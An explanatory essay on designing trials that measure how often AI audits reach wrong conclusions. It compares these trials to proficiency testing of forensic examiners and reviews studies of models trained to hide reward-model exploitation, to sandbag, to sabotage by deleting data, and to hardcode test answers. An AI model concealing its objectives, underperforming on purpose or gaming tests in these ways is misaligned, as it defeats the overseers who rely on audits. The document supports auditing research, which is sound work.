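Readers of the team's findings also need to know how often the procedure reaches a wrong conclusion. They can't learn this from the audit of the chat model, because nobody knows the right answer for that model. The team has to run the same procedure on models whose answer it already knows and count the mistakes.

### The record of fingerprint examiners

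Courts accepted fingerprint evidence for about a century before the first large study made such a count. In that study, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. They chose the non-matching pairs from difficult results in a search of 58 million people's prints.

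Examiners declared 6 false matches in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, or about 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching prints. Most examiners (85%) made at least one wrong exclusion, though 65% had said they were unaware of ever making one since their training. They had not learned their error rate from casework because nobody reveals the right answer there.

No two examiners in the study made the same false match, so blind verification by a second examiner would probably have caught all six. Wrong exclusions were less independent because some pairs mislead many people. Two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same matching pair about 0.85% of the time, compared with 0.56% (0.075²) if their errors were unrelated.

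Most of the examiners were volunteers and all of them knew it was a test, so the figures may not describe their ordinary work.

### Announced and blind tests

Accredited laboratories have to test their examiners regularly, and they usually announce the tests. In a blind test, the examiner believes the case is real. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 comparison in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on blind samples than on announced ones.

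Hundl and colleagues describe how the Houston Forensic Science Center slips invented cases into its ordinary work, aiming for 5% of each section's caseload. A separate quality division makes up names and addresses, prepares the evidence and sends it through the police property room. Between 2015 and 2018, analysts completed 901 of these cases, and the laboratory judged all the results satisfactory.

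Analysts recognised 51 of the cases as tests. The clues included handwriting too neat for a police officer on some submission forms, and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold one. The laboratory gives a gift card to anyone who spots a test and explains how, then uses the explanation to improve the next test.

Examiners can make no false calls and still have a weakness. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports no false identifications or false eliminations in 51 blind firearms cases. But examiners answered "inconclusive" in 106 of 143 comparisons (74%) when the items came from different guns, and in 119 of 386 (31%) when they came from the same gun. Although the laboratory counts a justified "inconclusive" as satisfactory and had made some of the comparisons hard on purpose, these examiners seldom cleared a gun that had not fired the bullet.

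Expectations can also distort a test. Scurich and Albright (2026) examine a commercial firearms test from 2023 in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*. Examiners usually get 1% or fewer of this company's questions wrong, and its president has acknowledged commercial pressure to keep the tests easy. In the 2023 test, none of the four questioned bullets came from the known gun. One was easy to eliminate, but on the other three, examiners declared a false match 19% of the time.

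An investigation by the examiners' professional association found several causes, including some participants' assumption that a match had to be present. An AI auditor who expects every trial model to have a hidden fault could make the same mistake.

### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known blind auditing game, in which auditors look for something that others have planted in a model. Here they looked for a hidden objective concerning reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers made up 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate.

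They planted the objective by first training Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described the 52 errors as real, then training it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the five they had held back, which shared nothing with the others except that they supposedly earned high scores. The researchers concluded that it had learned to seek high scores in general. They also trained it not to admit this.

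Four teams then investigated the model, three of which could search a sample of its training data. After a period of open exploration, each team was told one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Teams chatted with the model, wrote the opening words of its answers for it, and used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious features.

The three teams with training data gave the right answer. Each found the small set of documents about reward-model errors, and could then read the full list of errors or ask the model for it. The fourth team, which had no training data, failed. Access to data is the obvious explanation, but only one team worked without it, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

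The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. They gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the autoencoder's active features until one led to the incriminating documents. Anthropic found the documents equally well by searching the training data with the same sentence, so this success didn't show that the autoencoder had revealed something the model was concealing. The autoencoder did better on another task. Given a recipe with misplaced chocolate, the search returned only more recipes, while the active features included some about reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they affected the model's use of chocolate.

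The exercise provides little evidence about confirmation bias because the auditors knew that something was wrong with the model. An auditor who sees a hidden objective in every model would have had an advantage.

An audit method that works on one model with a planted objective may not work even on a close copy. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, using the same documents but a simpler form of later training. Two ways of questioning the model had revealed the objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts on the original, but they almost never worked on the copy. The researchers found a feature that was active when the model exploited the errors. But they already knew the objective when they picked that feature from the 20 most active, and they ran no auditing game, so they can't say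 whether it would have helped someone who didn't know the objective.

### Good evidence and wrong hypotheses

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit many times. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they combined two methods of planting it with two methods of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. In each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

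The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The most helpful added tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, and it raised success to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they did help in particular cases. For one group of models, they raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16.

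Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them alone but did not help the agent. The first of three reasons Sheshadri and colleagues give is that the agent underused the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered a basic text-completion tool, the agent never called it.

Another reason is that tools distracted the agent. In one set-up, it could read summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program. In runs where it did, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised by itself. Overall success fell to 30.9%. This resembles the bias of testing only a favoured explanation, although here the explanation came from a tool.

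The agent also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

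Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. The finding still matters because a lineup depends on someone proposing the true explanation, so trials should score whether anyone proposed it as well as which explanation the examiner chose.

*AuditBench* can't measure false accusations. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent's instructions included this fact. An audit with one right guess and nine wrong ones counted as a full success.

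### Trials that include clean models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, counted false accusations. One team trained two models to sandbag, or hide an ability during a test, and prepared three clean models, some with harmless oddities such as switching languages or using too many double negatives. To win, the auditors had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each clean model no more than 50%.

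After 160 hours of work, the auditors judged all three clean models to be sandbagging, each with a probability above 90%, and cleared one of the two sandbaggers. They were right about only one of the five models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they were right about two. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the auditors exaggerated their confidence, but the errors clearly leaned toward false accusation. The auditors had read harmless oddities as signs of sandbagging, a habit that would not have lowered their score in a game without clean models.

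A later audit went much better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's internal work, for example by deleting data, and prepared two clean versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who audits models before real releases then had two hours to judge all five.

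The researcher identified every model correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each clean model. The automated agent's reports and average scores revealed only one saboteur. The agent had flagged the damning conversations with the other two, but these barely affected the averages, which covered thousands of conversations, many with milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

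This test was easy because the researchers did not train the saboteurs to hide. It was also very small. Someone guessing at random would label all five models correctly one time in 32, or one time in ten if they knew that three were saboteurs. The audit accused neither of the two clean models, but with so few, the 95% upper limit on its false accusation rate is 78%.

In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), auditors received pairs of models, one compromised and one clean, and had to identify the compromised one. In the first round, the compromised image classifiers labelled any image with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. One method, comparing the two models' responses to images altered to cause mistakes, identified the compromised model 82% of the time, and 100% with a hint pointing to trucks. Another method got 11 of 15 pairs right, which random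 guessing would match or beat about 6% of the time.

With language models, the auditors usually needed hints about the hidden behaviour. In one round, they could identify the compromised model from its files alone, because it had extra components that its twin lacked.

A clean twin is a good control, but the auditors had to choose between the two models, so they never had to consider that both might be clean.

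| Trial | What the auditors knew | Clean models | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Something was wrong with the model | None | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, *AuditBench* | Every model had a planted behaviour | None | Not measured |
| Balappanawar and colleagues | One model in each pair was compromised | One in each pair | Same as a wrong choice |
| Taylor and colleagues | Some models might be sandbagging | 3 of 5 | 3, then 2 |
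| Treutlein and colleagues | Some models might be saboteurs | 2 of 5 | 0 |

Only the last two trials could have caught an auditor who accuses everyone, and together they used five clean models.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Training a model on one narrow topic leaves traces that ordinary training might not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' internal activity before and after such training. In 33 planted models, the difference revealed the topic, even on unrelated text. The paper calls these traces artificially strong and recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that auditors could often uncover an implanted fact by asking a model whether it had any "surprising beliefs", because of quirks in the documents used to train it. *Diff Mining* (2026)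 cites researchers who consider narrowly trained models unsuitable as realistic tests for auditors.

The objection is sound, but planted behaviours are not always easy to find. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. That 29-point gap is larger than the improvement from the best tool. Taylor and colleagues point out that deliberate training may produce sandbagging that is harder to detect than the accidental kind, since the model doesn't have to reason about it in writing. A success rate on planted models therefore describes those models and their training, and nobody yet knows how to convert it into a rate for natural behaviours.

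Failures are easier to interpret than passes. Scurich and Albright compare a proficiency test to checking a measuring instrument, where failing undermines any claim to accuracy even though passing doesn't guarantee accurate measurements in the field. If an audit can't find a strong, artificial cause, there is little reason to trust it to find a weak one.

The objection is also weaker for false accusations, which depend on how an auditor treats clean models. But the clean models need extra training too, or an auditor could pass by noticing which models someone had altered.

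### A trial set for the invented case

The team builds its trial models from an older model that refuses matched test and ordinary requests equally often. It can't use the chat model under audit, because that model already refuses test requests more often, for reasons nobody fully knows. A colleague who takes no part in the audits trains 300 copies of the older model, using small add-on components to limit the cost, and merges each component into its copy so that the files look alike.

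| Trial model | What the colleague trains | What the auditors suspect | Correct verdict | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-present | More refusals when a request has a certain cue, such as looking like a test | That cue | Supported | 100 |
| True-absent | More refusals for a similar cue, such as neat formatting | The first cue | Not supported | 100 |
| Clean | A harmless habit that doesn't affect refusals | Any of the cues | Not supported | 100 |

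The true-absent models matter most for confirmation bias, because they give the auditors a plausible but false explanation. Each cue appears equally often as a true and a false suspicion, so an examiner can't do well by favouring "test". The colleague mixes every training set with unrelated conversations, then checks each true-present and true-absent model on requests that separate the two cues, such as untidy tests and neatly formatted shopping lists. If both cues increase refusals, the colleague discards the model.

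The training determines why a model refuses, but not what any one feature represents. The team can therefore use the trial to score the audit's final claim about the cause of the refusals. They can score the feature's label separately by checking whether the feature responds to the suspected cue or the similar one.

To estimate a rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the team needs about

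n = (1.96 / m)² × p × (1 − p)

models. For a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 62 models if the true rate is 80% and 97 if it is 50%, the worst case. A hundred true-present models are therefore enough to measure the detection rate to within 10 points.

The team wants to show that the auditors falsely accuse fewer than 5% of clean models. This takes 59 clean models if the auditors accuse none of them, 93 if they accuse one, and 124 if they accuse two. With 100 clean models, the team can show it only if the auditors accuse at most one.

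Like the lineups, the models have to be independent, but models that share a cue are not. The usual correction divides the number of models by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the number of models per cue and r is the correlation between their results. If r is 0.1, 100 models count as about 53 independent models with ten per cue, and about 91 with two per cue. The team therefore uses 50 cues, with two models for each.

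A team that has only 20 models of each kind should still run the trial, but it should report the uncertainty. A detection rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. If the audit made no false accusations in 20 clean models, the upper limit on its false accusation rate would still be 14%.

Suppose the full trial gives these results:

| Trial model | Supported | Not supported | Unresolved |
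|---|---|---|---|
| True-present | 70 | 8 | 22 |
| True-absent | 12 | 61 | 27 |
| Clean | 1 | 90 | 9 |

When a similar explanation was the true one, the audit supported the wrong one 12% of the time (plausible range 7% to 20%). Testing on the clean models alone would have missed this, because the audit made almost no errors on them. If half of the team's suspicions are true and the rest are false because a similar explanation is the true one, 85% of the findings the audit supports will be right. That falls to 59% if only a fifth of the suspicions are true.

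The trial can also measure how much more tempting a false label is than a filler, replacing the guess of up to three times. Suppose the examiner sees one lineup for each true-absent model and chooses the false suspected label 24 times and each filler an average of 4 times. The false label is then six times as tempting, and the upper estimate of wrong labels among the 200 doubles from 18 to 36. Six is probably too high for ordinary labels, because the colleague chose these false explanations to be tempting.

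The auditors know that this is a trial, so the team should later mix known cases into its ordinary audits without telling the auditors which they are. If known cases make up 5% of audits, which is Houston's target, collecting 100 blind cases would take about 2,000 audits, which is realistic only for automated screening. Before using the cases, the team can show someone the file names, sizes and dates of real and trial models and ask them to pick out the trials. If that person does better than chance, the auditors may also be able to tell them apart.
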